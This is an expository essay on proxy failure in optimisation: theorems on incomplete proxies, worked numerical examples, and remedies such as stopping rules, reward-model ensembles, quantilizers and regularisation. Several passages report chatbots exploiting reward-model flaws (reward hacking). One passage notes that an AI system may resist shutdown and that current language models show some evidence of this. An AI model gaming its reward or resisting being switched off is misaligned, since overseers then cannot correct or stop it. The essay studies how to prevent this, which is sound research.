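Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore needed a further condition to separate harmful cases from harmless ones, and they chose compactness. A set of points is compact if it includes its own edges and doesn't extend for ever in any direction. They require that, for every number r, the set of states that fit the budget and have a true utility of at least r is compact, ignoring the lower bounds. Roughly, if people push the world far enough in any direction, the result must either exceed the budget or have low true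 utility.

The example with happiness and beauty meets this condition. The budget keeps both attributes below log₂ 20, or 4.32, so in a state worth at least r, neither attribute can fall below r − 4.32. The example with a true utility of x + 2y does not meet it. The states (−2, 3) and (−10, 7) both fit the budget and are worth 4, and x can keep falling without limit as y rises to keep the worth at 4.

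Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that diminishing returns make the condition hold if true utility and cost are both sums with a separate term for each attribute, and every extra unit of an attribute costs at least some fixed amount. Diminishing returns here means that, as an attribute increases, the extra utility per unit of extra cost never rises and eventually approaches zero.

The second theorem shows that if the compactness condition holds, maximising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring true utility down to or below any given level, however low, as long as the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, this guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

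We can follow the reasoning in Neth's example by letting y go below 0. Among the feasible states worth at least 4, the one with the highest x is about (4.26, −0.26). (Compactness ensures that such a state exists.) If y can go any lower, people can trade a little more of it for a little more x. This gives them more x than any feasible state worth at least 4, so true utility must fall below 4. If the lower bound of y were −10, maximising x would lead to about (4.32, −10), which is worth −5.68.

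Neth objects that the theorem proves too little, because it depends on how low the lower bounds are. In his example y can't go below 0, so maximising x doesn't harm the people who start at (2, 2). For them, the theorem shows only that maximising x would do harm if y could fall below about −0.26. The theorem can't establish that a proxy will do harm in a world whose lower bounds are already fixed.

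Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention the requirement about lower bounds, but they also write that the robot's states will be "unboundedly undesirable in the limit". That can't be true while the lower bounds stay fixed, because more of every attribute is better. True utility can therefore never fall below its value when all the attributes are at their lower bounds, which is 0 in the example.

The condition can hold even when the proxy does no harm. Suppose true utility is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and the attributes must satisfy 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither below 0. This meets the condition, but raising x reduces the largest possible y so much that the best state is (0, 3.58), which is also the state that maximises y.

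Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and because users' attention is limited, the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Maximising it raises true utility at first, but true utility then levels off and falls below its starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find an eventual loss whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

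The size of this loss depends on where the website starts. In the best state, each attribute is 5 and the total is 20. If the proxy is the sum of two attributes, maximising it raises each of them to 7.07 and leaves the others at 0, for a total of 14.1. A website that started with a higher total is therefore worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine a good starting point, in which a chronological or random ranking provides plenty of diversity and well-being. A website that started with 3 for every attribute, a total of 12, would be better off after maximising the proxy.

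Neth also objects that compactness rules out too much, because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. If utility never falls below 0, then every affordable state is worth at least 0, and without the lower bounds the affordable states go on for ever. To see why this is a problem, suppose we replace x + y with

σ(x + y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x + y)),

which squeezes every value into the range between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the states. The best state is still (3.32, 3.32), maximising x still leads to (4.25, 0), and people who start at (3, 3) still end up worse off. But the example no longer meets the condition. Neth adds that there are independent reasons to prefer utility functions with limits, because unlimited ones cause problems in decisions under uncertainty.

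### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. One of them, Minimal Balance, requires every best feasible state to have at least one omitted attribute above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy pushes all the omitted attributes to their lower bounds, so if Minimal Balance holds, the result can't be a best state. The example with happiness and beauty meets this condition because y is 3.32 in the best state.

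To support Minimal Balance, Neth imagines the attributes as people bargaining over a fixed amount of resources. A proxy is then a deal that only some of them negotiated, and an ideal deal would give something to at least one of those absent. Neth presents this only as a heuristic. The analogy is loose because a person may deserve a share even if the resources would do more good elsewhere, which isn't true of an attribute. A better reason to expect Minimal Balance is that people omit attributes because they are hard to measure, and such attributes can still be well worth spending resources on.

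Minimal Balance guarantees only that people will miss the best state, which may not bother someone who would welcome any improvement. For example, people who start at (2, 2) meet the condition and still gain from maximising x.

Actual Balance compares outcomes with the starting state instead. It requires some omitted attribute to start above its lower bound, and every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound to be worse than the start. Maximising the proxy drives that attribute to its lower bound, so it must end in a loss. In the example, people can achieve at most 4.25 with y at 0, so Actual Balance holds if they start at (3, 3) but not if they start at (2, 2).

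Neth gives the example of a university department that judges its research by counting publications. The department may do better overall by publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant. Actual Balance holds if no number of papers could make up for reducing their significance to the minimum.

Both conditions also make weaker demands on true utility than compactness does:

| Condition | What people must be able to say about true utility | What follows if they maximise the proxy |
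|---|---|---|
| Compactness | How large the differences between states are | True utility falls below any given level, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough |
| Minimal Balance | Which feasible states are best | They miss the best states |
| Actual Balance | Which states are better than which | They end up worse off than they started |

Changing the unit or zero point of the utility scale never affects compactness, but the function σ shows that other changes can, even if they keep the states in the same order. Actual Balance still holds after any change that keeps the order, and Neth notes that the order doesn't have to rank every pair of states. Minimal Balance still holds even after any reordering of the states below the best ones.

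This partly answers another NeurIPS referee, who doubted that a single number could represent human preferences. People may be sure that a world with no beauty would be worse than the present one, even if they can't say how much happiness a given amount of beauty is worth.

### Is the starting point good enough?

Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because he thinks the world is at least somewhat well-rounded and there is usually some reason for the way things are. He compares this with Chesterton's fence, the writer G. K. Chesterton's advice not to take down a fence until you know why someone put it up.

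The essay *Constructing Goodhart* offers a more specific reason, using an old story about Soviet factories that made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails because officials judged the factories by how many they produced. If a factory can make more nails without making them smaller or weaker, everyone will agree to do so, and it has probably already happened. After that, making more nails means making them smaller or weaker. Economists call such a state Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can improve one thing without making another worse.

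In Neth's example, the Pareto optimal states are those that use the whole budget. Each is worth more than 4.25 unless one attribute is 0, so anyone who starts at one with some of each attribute and maximises x ends up worse off. True utility may still rise at first. From (2, 4), where there is too little happiness, it rises from 6 to 6.64 before falling to 4.25.

This result depends on each extra unit of an attribute using more of the budget than the last. With a budget of x + y ≤ 5 and a true utility of x + 2y, the point (2, 3) uses the whole budget, but maximising y moves to (0, 5) and raises utility from 8 to 10. Real starting points can also be worse than those assumed in the essay. If a factory is making nails too large for anyone to use, a smaller mould will let it make more nails of a more useful size.

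A proxy can also do harm when Actual Balance fails. Suppose there is a third attribute, z, which the proxy also omits. True utility is x + y + z, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 24. People start at (2, 2, 2), where utility is 6. Maximising x raises it to 4.46 but reduces y and z to 0, so utility falls by 1.54. Actual Balance fails here because people could make up for losing y alone by raising x and z to 3.52 each, for a total of 7.05. They could make up for losing z alone in the same way. Actual Balance concerns the loss of one omitted attribute at a time, but maximising the proxy minimises all of them together. A weaker condition would cover this case, requiring only that the start be better than every feasible state in which all the omitted attributes are at their lower bounds.

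### How much do people lose?

Neth measures the damage in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the true utility of the best feasible state minus the true utility of the state that maximises the proxy. Actual proxy loss is the true utility of the starting state minus the true utility of the state that maximises the proxy.

| Start | True utility at the start | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
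| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.40 | 6 − 4.25 = 1.75 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.40 | 4 − 4.25 = −0.25 |

(2.40 comes from unrounded values.) Ideal loss is the same for both groups because it doesn't depend on where they started. Actual loss cannot exceed ideal loss, since no starting state is better than the best one.

Neth uses ideal loss to assess whether finding out true utility is worth the trouble. If measuring beauty and learning how much it matters reduces utility by less than 2.40, people do better by doing so and maximising true utility than by maximising x.

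They can also do nothing. For people at (3, 3), this is worth 6, so they should measure beauty only if it costs less than 0.64, and otherwise do nothing. People at (2, 2) should measure beauty if it costs up to 2.40, and maximise x if it costs more. At a cost of 1, only the second group should measure beauty.

These sums need more information about true utility than Actual Balance does. A ranking of states is enough to show that people at (3, 3) will lose, but not whether the loss is larger than the cost of a survey. The definitions also assume that only one state maximises the proxy. If there are several, Neth suggests using the worst of them.

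### Limits of the model

In its summary of the reviews, NeurIPS praised the paper for "formalizing accepted lore" but noted concerns about how well the results apply to real settings.

The theorems describe only where the process ends, not how quickly it gets there, so the harm could arrive in a week or in a thousand years. On the route from (3, 3) in the earlier table, x completes 80% of its rise before true utility drops below its starting level. People who could raise x only a little would do no harm on that route. The basic model also allows much worse routes. Someone could raise x from 3 to 3.01 while destroying all the beauty, which increases the proxy but immediately cuts true utility from 6 to 3.01. Neth accepts that his results concern the long run, but thinks it would be foolish to hope that nobody will live to see it.

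The basic model also contains no uncertainty. Neth shows that the results still hold if each number in a state stands for the expected level of an attribute. But true utility then depends only on those expected levels, so the model can't represent anyone who cares which levels occur together in a gamble, like the job-seeker for whom salary and holidays were complements.

In the model, only the effort to raise the proxy changes the world. In reality, other events may keep an omitted attribute above its minimum, though Neth thinks it would be unwise to rely on this. Other people may also respond to the proxy for their own reasons. Economists studied this well before Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) traces the idea to a 1991 paper by Holmström and Milgrom, who found that people with several tasks shift their effort towards the ones others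 can measure. A teacher who cares about her pupils may not shift all her effort, so an omitted attribute could stay above its minimum. But the model can't represent teaching to the test, because it treats every reading of x as accurate.

Adding the missing attributes to the proxy doesn't always solve the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to agents that care about every attribute people care about, and still finds conditions under which a proxy can be partly or completely catastrophic. In Neth's example, a wrong weight is enough to cause a loss. Maximising the proxy x + 0.1y leads to (4.18, 0.86), which is worth 5.05, so people who started at (3, 3) lose 0.95. They would break even if the proxy gave beauty a weight of 0.25, and gain if the weight were closer to the correct value of 1.

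The results also depend on attributes competing for resources, but many attributes support one another. Suppose a freelance writer divides 12 hours a day between work and rest, and her hourly output is proportional to the hours she rests. With r hours of rest, her daily output is r × (12 − r). If she maximises output alone, she will rest for six hours. If true utility is her output plus four times her hours of rest, this gives a utility of 60, close to the maximum of 64. If she had been resting for only two hours a day, her utility would have been 28, so she would more than double it by maximising a proxy that omits rest.

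Even when attributes compete, people may be unable to trade one for the other, because a single action often affects several attributes. Suppose the only way to raise happiness in Neth's example is to build parks, which add half a unit of beauty for every unit of happiness. People who start at (3, 3) and maximise x will then stop at about (3.42, 3.21), where the budget runs out. This is worth 6.64, almost exactly the best possible result, although the proxy and the budget are the same as before. But once someone finds a way to raise happiness without parks, people who keep maximising x will give up the parks too and end at (4.25, 0).

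## How can a proxy be used without causing harm?

A shortage of alternatives protected beauty in the case of the parks, but people who maximise a proxy can't rely on such a shortage to protect what the proxy omits. They can reduce the risk by measuring more, changing the proxy over time, stopping early, using several proxies, or staying close to familiar behaviour. All these remedies require some knowledge of true utility.

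### Measuring what the proxy omits

The most direct remedy is to find what the proxy omits and include it. By Neth's test, this is better than maximising the proxy if the utility given up to do this is no more than the ideal proxy loss, which was 2.40 in the example with happiness (x) and beauty (y).

People who don't know true utility can't calculate this loss, so they have to estimate it before deciding whether to pay to measure beauty. If they think the loss is equally likely to be 0.4 or 2.4, the measurement has an expected benefit of 1.4. They should be willing to pay 1 for it, although half the time it won't be worth the money.

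They don't need to measure exactly how much beauty matters. If they give it half the weight it deserves, they will maximise x + 0.5y and reach about (3.74, 2.74), which is worth 6.47. This recovers 93% of what they would lose by ignoring beauty. Giving it twice the correct weight works equally well, because the example is symmetrical.

This calculation assumes that officials can measure beauty itself. If a city counts visits to its parks instead, it has only added a second proxy, and officials can raise the number of visits without making the parks more beautiful.

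### Changing the proxy over time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied remedies that leave the proxy incomplete. The simplest is to hold every omitted attribute at its present level. People at (3, 3) who can't reduce beauty will raise happiness to 3.58 before they run out of budget. The result is worth 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. But people have to protect every omitted attribute, including any they haven't thought of, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult.

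Another remedy is to replace the proxy at regular intervals. To choose the next one, people compare the sensitivity of each attribute, which is how much true utility rises for each extra unit of the budget spent on it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

where U is true utility, C is cost and sᵢ is the level of the attribute. At (4, 2), a small increase in happiness uses four times as much of the budget as the same increase in beauty, so beauty is four times as sensitive.

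In the strongest version of the procedure, each proxy includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, valued as they are in true utility, and people hold the others fixed. Maximising this proxy moves resources from where they do the least good to where they do the most. Suppose we add a third attribute, friendship (z), so that true utility is x + y + z and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 24. People start at (4, 2, 2) and maximise each proxy fully before replacing it.

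| Round | Attributes in the proxy | Resulting state | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (4, 2, 2) | 8 |
| 1 | Happiness and beauty | (3.32, 3.32, 2) | 8.64 |
| 2 | Happiness and friendship | (2.81, 3.32, 2.81) | 8.94 |
| 3 | Beauty and friendship | (2.81, 3.09, 3.09) | 8.98 |

The best state is (3, 3, 3), which is worth 9. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the procedure converges to a best state if their compactness condition holds, utility and cost are smooth, utility has no increasing returns, and costs don't rise more slowly as attributes increase.

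If people can't hold the other attributes fixed, the guarantee is much weaker. Between two checks, a robot could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately. If the robot never wastes resources, a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes guarantees an improvement, but only near the current state. People then have to update the proxy before the robot changes the world very much, and the robot must not prevent this.

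Neth objects that this remedy requires the measurements that people lacked when they chose a proxy. Any attribute might become the most or least sensitive, so people have to be able to measure every attribute. They also need to know true utility to calculate the sensitivities, and they can hardly hold an attribute constant without knowing whether it is changing.

These are serious objections to the full procedure, but people can sometimes rank sensitivities without measuring them. A mayor may be confident that another million dollars would do more good in parks than on roads, even if she can't say how much good it would do in either case. Neth accepts that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent proxy failure. He also cites the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that people have to keep updating their rules of thumb when others are trying to manipulate them.

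### Stopping before true utility falls

Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule for someone who knows only how far the proxy could differ from the true reward. They treat the two rewards as directions, as in the example of the walker with a faulty compass. Suppose she knows that her compass is wrong by at most θ degrees, but not which way. If her path is at an angle φ to the direction the compass gives, the true direction could be as much as φ + θ away from her path. She is sure not to lose ground if this total is no more than 90 degrees, which is the same as

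cos φ ≥ sin θ.

Here cos φ is the distance she moves in the compass's direction per metre walked, so she can calculate it without knowing where north is. She should stop as soon as cos φ falls below sin θ.

In the earlier example, the compass pointed 60 degrees too far east, and the fence was at 75 degrees to the compass's direction. Because cos 75° (0.26) is less than sin 60° (0.87), she stops at the fence and keeps her 50 metres of progress. She also stops if she knows that her compass is wrong by at most 30 degrees, because sin 30° (0.5) is still greater than 0.26. If the compass points 30 degrees too far east, she could have gone another 28 metres north by following the fence north-west for 40 metres. She gives this up because the same turn would have taken her away from her goal if the compass had pointed 30 degrees too far west.

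In the experiments with small artificial worlds, the rule prevented every fall in true reward. But stopping early gave up reward when no fall was coming. The average loss was between 10% and 44%, depending on the size and type of world, and it was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The rule therefore suits situations where avoiding a fall matters more than making the largest possible gain.

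The rule also depends on a correct value for θ. If the proxy is further from the true reward than θ allows, the result can be as bad as not stopping. Overestimating θ only makes people stop sooner than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the data used to learn the proxy, or from expert judgements of the true reward. They also suggest that people could use a similar test to decide when to collect more information about what they value, and then continue with a better proxy.

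Neth describes a version that requires less information, because people only need to know whether things are getting better or worse. They maximise the best proxy they can construct, stop if true utility starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. They may never reach the best state, and could lose a little if true utility falls from the start, but they avoid the long decline.

Even this can be hard if the effects take time to appear. Suppose people start at (3, 3), raise happiness until the budget runs out, and then give up one unit of beauty a year for more happiness. True utility begins to fall from 6.58 as soon as they start trading. If they learn about the fall a year later, they will stop at 6, no better off than when they started, and if they learn about it after two years, they will stop at 5.17.

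True utility can also change for unrelated reasons. A drought can make a good policy look harmful, and an economic boom can hide the damage from a bad one. A comparison group, such as the placebo group in the trial of heart drugs, helps people separate the effects of an intervention from other changes, but a government that introduces a policy everywhere at once has no such group.

People also have to be able to stop using a proxy when it fails. Neth notes that laws or institutions may require officials to continue with it, and that an AI system may resist being switched off. There is some evidence that current language models do this, though he adds that it is unclear how much is role-play.

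### Using several proxies

If several proxies have different errors, an option that exploits a flaw in one will probably score badly on the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this idea in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers. As in OpenAI's experiments, a larger reward model stood in for human judgement. The researchers trained five smaller models on the same data, varying only the order of the data and some random starting values. In some runs they mislabelled a quarter of the data to imitate disagreement between human judges.

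They combined the five scores in three ways. The first was to take the mean and the second was to take the lowest score. The third was to take the mean and subtract a penalty for disagreement, measured by the variance of the scores. Here is an example with invented scores:

| | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | −1.6 |
| Answer B | 3, 3, 2.5, 2, 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.4 |

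One model's enthusiasm is enough to give answer A the higher mean, but answer B wins by either of the more cautious methods.

When Coste and colleagues used the scores to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, quality never declined with either cautious method, but it eventually declined with the plain mean when the data was mislabelled. All three methods improved the final result over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean data and 75% with mislabelled data.

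In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced the decline, and adding a small penalty for changing the chatbot's behaviour eliminated it. With a single reward model, eliminating the decline took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the quality of the answers. Four or five reward models were usually enough for the cautious methods.

These five models had the same training data and began as copies of the same language model, so they could easily share errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) investigated this using preferences from real people. It compared groups of reward models built from one language model with groups in which each member came from a separately trained language model. The second kind of group was more varied and worked better. In one test, the researchers used the largest of these reward models to choose among summaries,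 and a still larger reward model to score the results. The larger model scored the chosen summary above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when a single model chose, 87.3% with the first kind of group and 90% with the second.

Even in the more varied groups, the models shared some mistakes. After training with one of these groups, a chatbot wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human data. Summaries became twice as long and copied more of the original text. When the researchers trained a program to write factually accurate summaries, it wrote shorter ones and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that claims less has fewer chances to be wrong. Every model in the group rewarded these habits, so a penalty for disagreement couldn't prevent them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest the models make the same mistakes when answers are far from anything in their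 training data.

Extra proxies help much less when they share errors. In the earlier example of regressional error, an option that scored 3 on one proxy had an expected true value of 1.5. If the option averages 3 across five such proxies with independent errors, its expected true value is 2.5. But if half of each error's variance is common to all five, the expected true value is only 1.88, and adding more such proxies cannot raise it above 2 if the average stays at 3.

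Researchers have since reduced the computing resources needed to use groups of reward models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a single reward model with three separate output layers, which performed about as well as three full reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other methods, including averaging the parameters of reward models trained under different conditions. But outputs that share most of a model seem especially likely to make the same mistakes.

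Neth makes the more general point that every proxy in a set can omit an attribute that nobody can measure. If a city tracks income, employment and house prices but has no measure of beauty, adding a fourth economic statistic won't protect its parks.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

A proxy is usually most reliable for the kinds of action people already take. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this idea in a 2016 workshop paper on what she called quantilizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a machine that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

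A quantilizer starts with a baseline, such as the range of strategies that human traders normally use. It ranks them by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, with the same relative probabilities as in the baseline. No strategy can become more than 1/q times as likely as before. If harm is never negative, this means that

expected harm ≤ (expected harm of the baseline) / q.

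Suppose ordinary traders have a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing a strategy that crashes the market and does $1 million of damage. Their expected harm is $1,000. In the worst case, the crash strategies are also the most profitable. If profits follow a bell curve, the results are as follows:

| Fraction kept (q) | Average profit, in standard deviations above ordinary trading | Highest possible chance of a crash | Limit on expected harm |
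|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.1% | $1,000 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1% | $10,000 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 10% | $100,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 100% | $1,000,000 |

If one standard deviation of profit is worth $8,000, keeping the top 10% brings in an extra $14,000 on average, which is more than the largest possible expected harm. Keeping the top 1% brings in about $21,000 but could cause $100,000 of expected harm. *When to use quantilization* argues that the method is best when some fairly common actions are much better than the average one, and that otherwise imitating the baseline is often better.

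The limit holds however misleading the proxy is, and people can use it without knowing which strategies are dangerous. But they need a baseline that rarely does harm, and they have to apply the method to whole plans. If they pick from the top 10% separately at each of three steps, a disastrous sequence could become 10³ = 1,000 times as likely as in the baseline.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a more gradual limit. A program maximises the proxy minus a penalty for departing from a base policy, a method known as regularisation. They measure the departure with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

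χ² = the average, over what the new policy does, of (new frequency / old frequency) − 1.

If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The formula applies only if the base policy has some chance of doing anything the new policy might do.

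For the traders, keeping the top 10% makes each remaining strategy ten times as common, so χ² is 10 − 1 = 9. With a correlation of 0.9, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least (1.75 − 1.31)/0.9, or about 0.5. With a correlation of 0.8, it no longer guarantees a gain. Keeping the top 1% raises χ² to 99, and the formula then allows a loss of up to 1.86 even with a correlation of 0.9.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend two changes to the KL penalty that chatbot developers already use. One is to replace KL divergence with χ² divergence, which grows much faster when rare behaviour becomes common. In the earlier example of a chatbot that exploits a heavy-tailed error, the KL divergence was 0.02, but the χ² divergence would be about a million.

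The other method is to compare how often the two policies reach each state, as well as how they act there. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, one program's actions were always similar to the base policy's. It gave slightly less insulin at each step, but the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range.

The researchers tested both kinds of penalty on the tasks where maximising the proxy alone had done badly. The table gives the improvement over the base policy as a share of the improvement from training on the true reward.

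| Task | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 70% | 84% |
| Pandemic restrictions | 1% | 11% |
| Insulin doses | −3% | 86% |
| Watering tomatoes | 18% | 124% |

The last figure can exceed 100% because training on the true reward doesn't always find the best policy. For chatbot answers, where the researchers had no policy trained on the true reward for comparison, the true reward rose from 16.37 to 16.81 with the KL penalty and to 16.94 with the χ² penalty.

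These results use the penalty size that gave the highest true reward, which people couldn't identify in practice without measuring true reward. Under the theory, the recommended size is based on r, but estimating r also requires some measurements of true reward under the base policy. The pandemic result also shows that when the best policy is very different from the familiar one, a penalty for unfamiliarity prevents most of the possible improvement.

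People can combine these remedies, as Coste and colleagues did when they added a small penalty to a group of reward models. Which ones they can use depends on what they know:

| Remedy | What people need to know |
|---|---|
| Measure more | The levels of the omitted attributes, roughly how much they matter, and whether the likely benefit justifies the cost |
| Hold omitted attributes fixed | What all the omitted attributes are, and whether they are changing |
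| Update the proxy | Which attributes are most and least sensitive now, and how to trade them off |
| Stop by Karwowski and colleagues' rule | The largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward |
| Stop when things get worse | Whether true utility is falling, early enough to act, and whether the proxy is the cause |
| Use several proxies | That the proxies don't all share the same errors or omissions |
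| Use a quantilizer | A baseline with an acceptably low expected harm |
| Regularise towards a base policy | How often the base policy reaches each state and takes each action, and how well the proxy correlates with true reward under it |

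## Does dependence on proxies undermine utility maximisation as a way to decide?

Most remedies for proxy failure require people to do something other than choose a function and maximise it. Neth therefore thinks proxy failure is a problem for decision theory itself, or at least for anyone who hopes to use it to make real decisions.

### Neth's dilemma

His argument has four steps:

1. To decide by maximising, a person needs a function to maximise, which must be either true utility or a proxy.
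2. In many cases she can't use true utility, because nobody can write it down or measure everything it depends on.
3. Under plausible conditions, maximising any fixed proxy eventually makes things worse by the standard of true utility.
4. Procedures that tell people to maximise a function are therefore often self-defeating in the long run.

The second step has exceptions, since a cook deciding what to do with an egg can probably list nearly everything that matters to the decision. The third step relies on Actual Balance, the stronger of Neth's two conditions, because under Minimal Balance alone a proxy may still leave people better off than when they started.

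Neth applies the argument to cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a policy's gains and losses in money, and to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. He regards their metrics as proxies. For example, a hypothetical transport department approves one road a year, always the one that saves the most travel time. Its analysis leaves out peace and quiet, which becomes more valuable as quiet streets become scarcer.

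| Year | Gain in the analysis ($ million) | Value of lost quiet | True gain | Total true gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 15 |
| 4 | 10 | 11 | −1 | 14 |
| 5 | 10 | 14 | −4 | 10 |
| 6 | 10 | 17 | −7 | 3 |
| 7 | 10 | 20 | −10 | −7 |

Every year's analysis looks equally good, but the department should have stopped after the third road, and by the seventh the whole programme has done more harm than good.

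Neth doesn't examine any particular metric. His argument is also weaker against people who control only a small share of resources. In his example with happiness and beauty, people who started at (3, 3) and couldn't reduce beauty came close to the best possible state by maximising happiness. A donor who controls only the unspent part of the budget can't reduce beauty either, because she doesn't control the money that maintains it. Effective altruists would lose this protection if they persuaded governments to adopt their metrics.

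Neth compares the dilemma to an older one about induction, which is reasoning from past cases to new ones. In the 1940s, Nelson Goodman objected that the results of the formal inductive logic Rudolf Carnap was developing depend on which predicates people put into it. Suppose "grue" means green if first examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the same rule can predict that the first one examined after that date will be green or that it will be blue. Carnap agreed that people need a further theory of how to apply inductive logic. Decision theory similarly needs someone to supply a utility function, and Neth doubts that either a broad or a narrow one will do.

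### Obeying the axioms

Perhaps nobody needs to supply a utility function. Decision theorists often start from preferences instead, and require them to obey axioms like Savage's seven postulates. Representation theorems show that anyone whose preferences obey the axioms chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Some of these theorems take probabilities as given, while others, such as Savage's, derive them from her preferences. Either way, she never has to write the function down, so she seems to maximise her true utility without needing a proxy.

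Neth answers that the axioms give very little guidance, because they place no limits on what the utility function is like. People who care only about happiness and would sacrifice any amount of beauty for it can obey every axiom. Anyone who maximises a proxy is maximising some utility function, and so obeys the axioms. Neth adds that knowing an AI system obeyed them would not be reassuring, since it could do so and still kill everyone. Requiring the system to learn people's preferences doesn't avoid the problem either. Under suitable assumptions, learning someone's preferences is equivalent to learning their utility function, which people couldn't write down in the first place.

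The axioms do help people find inconsistencies. Suppose a job-seeker prefers job A to job C, and considers job B exactly as good as a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. The axioms then require her to prefer B to a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of C. But she can't use them to judge whether 60% was a sensible answer, or how to value a fourth job.

The theorems also assume completeness. In Savage's version, this means that a person has a preference between any two possible ways of assigning outcomes to states. People use proxies because they don't have all these preferences, so a theorem about someone who has them can't replace a proxy.

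### What makes an act right and how to decide

A different reply accepts that maximising is often a bad way to decide, but denies that this counts against utility as a standard. In 1971 the philosopher R. Eugene Bales pointed out that a utilitarian can be offering either a criterion of rightness (an account of what makes an act right) or a decision procedure (a method for choosing what to do). Even if the right act is the one with the best consequences, it doesn't follow that people should try to calculate consequences whenever they act.

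In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), Peter Railton described a "sophisticated consequentialist", who wants to lead the life with the best consequences but doesn't always decide by thinking about them. Similarly, a tennis player who is too anxious to win may win more often if he concentrates on the game.

On this view, people should judge proxies by the results of using them. Suppose a nurse has an hour to decide which of 20 patients need a doctor urgently. A full examination takes 30 minutes and gives the right answer 95% of the time. A simple score takes three minutes and gives the right answer 85% of the time. With the score, she can expect to sort 17 patients correctly, but with full examinations she would get through only two. Her decisions are right or wrong because of how they affect the patients' health, yet she does better with a procedure that ignores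 most of the available information about it.

Someone who takes this position can accept Neth's whole argument, because its conclusion is about decision procedures. She can also replace a proxy without changing what she values. Neth gives the example of sceptics who once treated chess as a test of intelligence and stopped when computers learned to play it well. Other people accuse them of moving the goalposts, but if chess was only ever a proxy for intelligence, it is reasonable to look for a better one after finding out how a machine can succeed without general intelligence. (A sceptic who rejects every test as soon as a machine passes it, without saying what the test missed, has a weaker defence.)

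People can judge a tool by true utility only if they know something about that utility. They can sometimes learn this from a sample. The hospital could find out how accurate the score is by both scoring and fully examining a few hundred patients, and then use the score alone for everyone else. People can't check a proxy this way if it omits something they can't measure or judge even in a small sample.

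### Proxies compared with judgement

Neth accepts that maximising a proxy can improve things in the short run. The transport department gained $15 million from its first three roads, and would have kept all of that gain if it had then noticed the loss of quiet and stopped building. His argument is therefore a reason to review a proxy regularly, but it doesn't show that people would have done better without one.

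Whether dependence on proxies undermines utility maximisation depends on the alternative, which is usually somebody's judgement. Organisations have adopted objective metrics partly because they distrust subjective impressions, which are often unjust. For example, an interviewer may unknowingly favour applicants who remind him of himself. A test avoids this, but coaching gradually makes it less reliable. Suppose a company loses 10% of the value of its appointments every year to the interviewer's bias, while with a test it loses nothing in the first year and four percentage points more each year after that. The test is better for three years and worse from the fourth. Even if the company never changes the test, the total losses from the two methods don't become equal until the end of the sixth year.

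Metrics also have the advantage that people who weren't present can read and check them. But Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), writing about measurement in psychology, argue that making a proxy easier to read can make it less faithful to what it measures. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, gives an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides, each enough to support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, so only people who knew the area could say how much land it was. A distant official can check acres much more easily, but a king who gave every soldier ten acres would leave some much better off than others.

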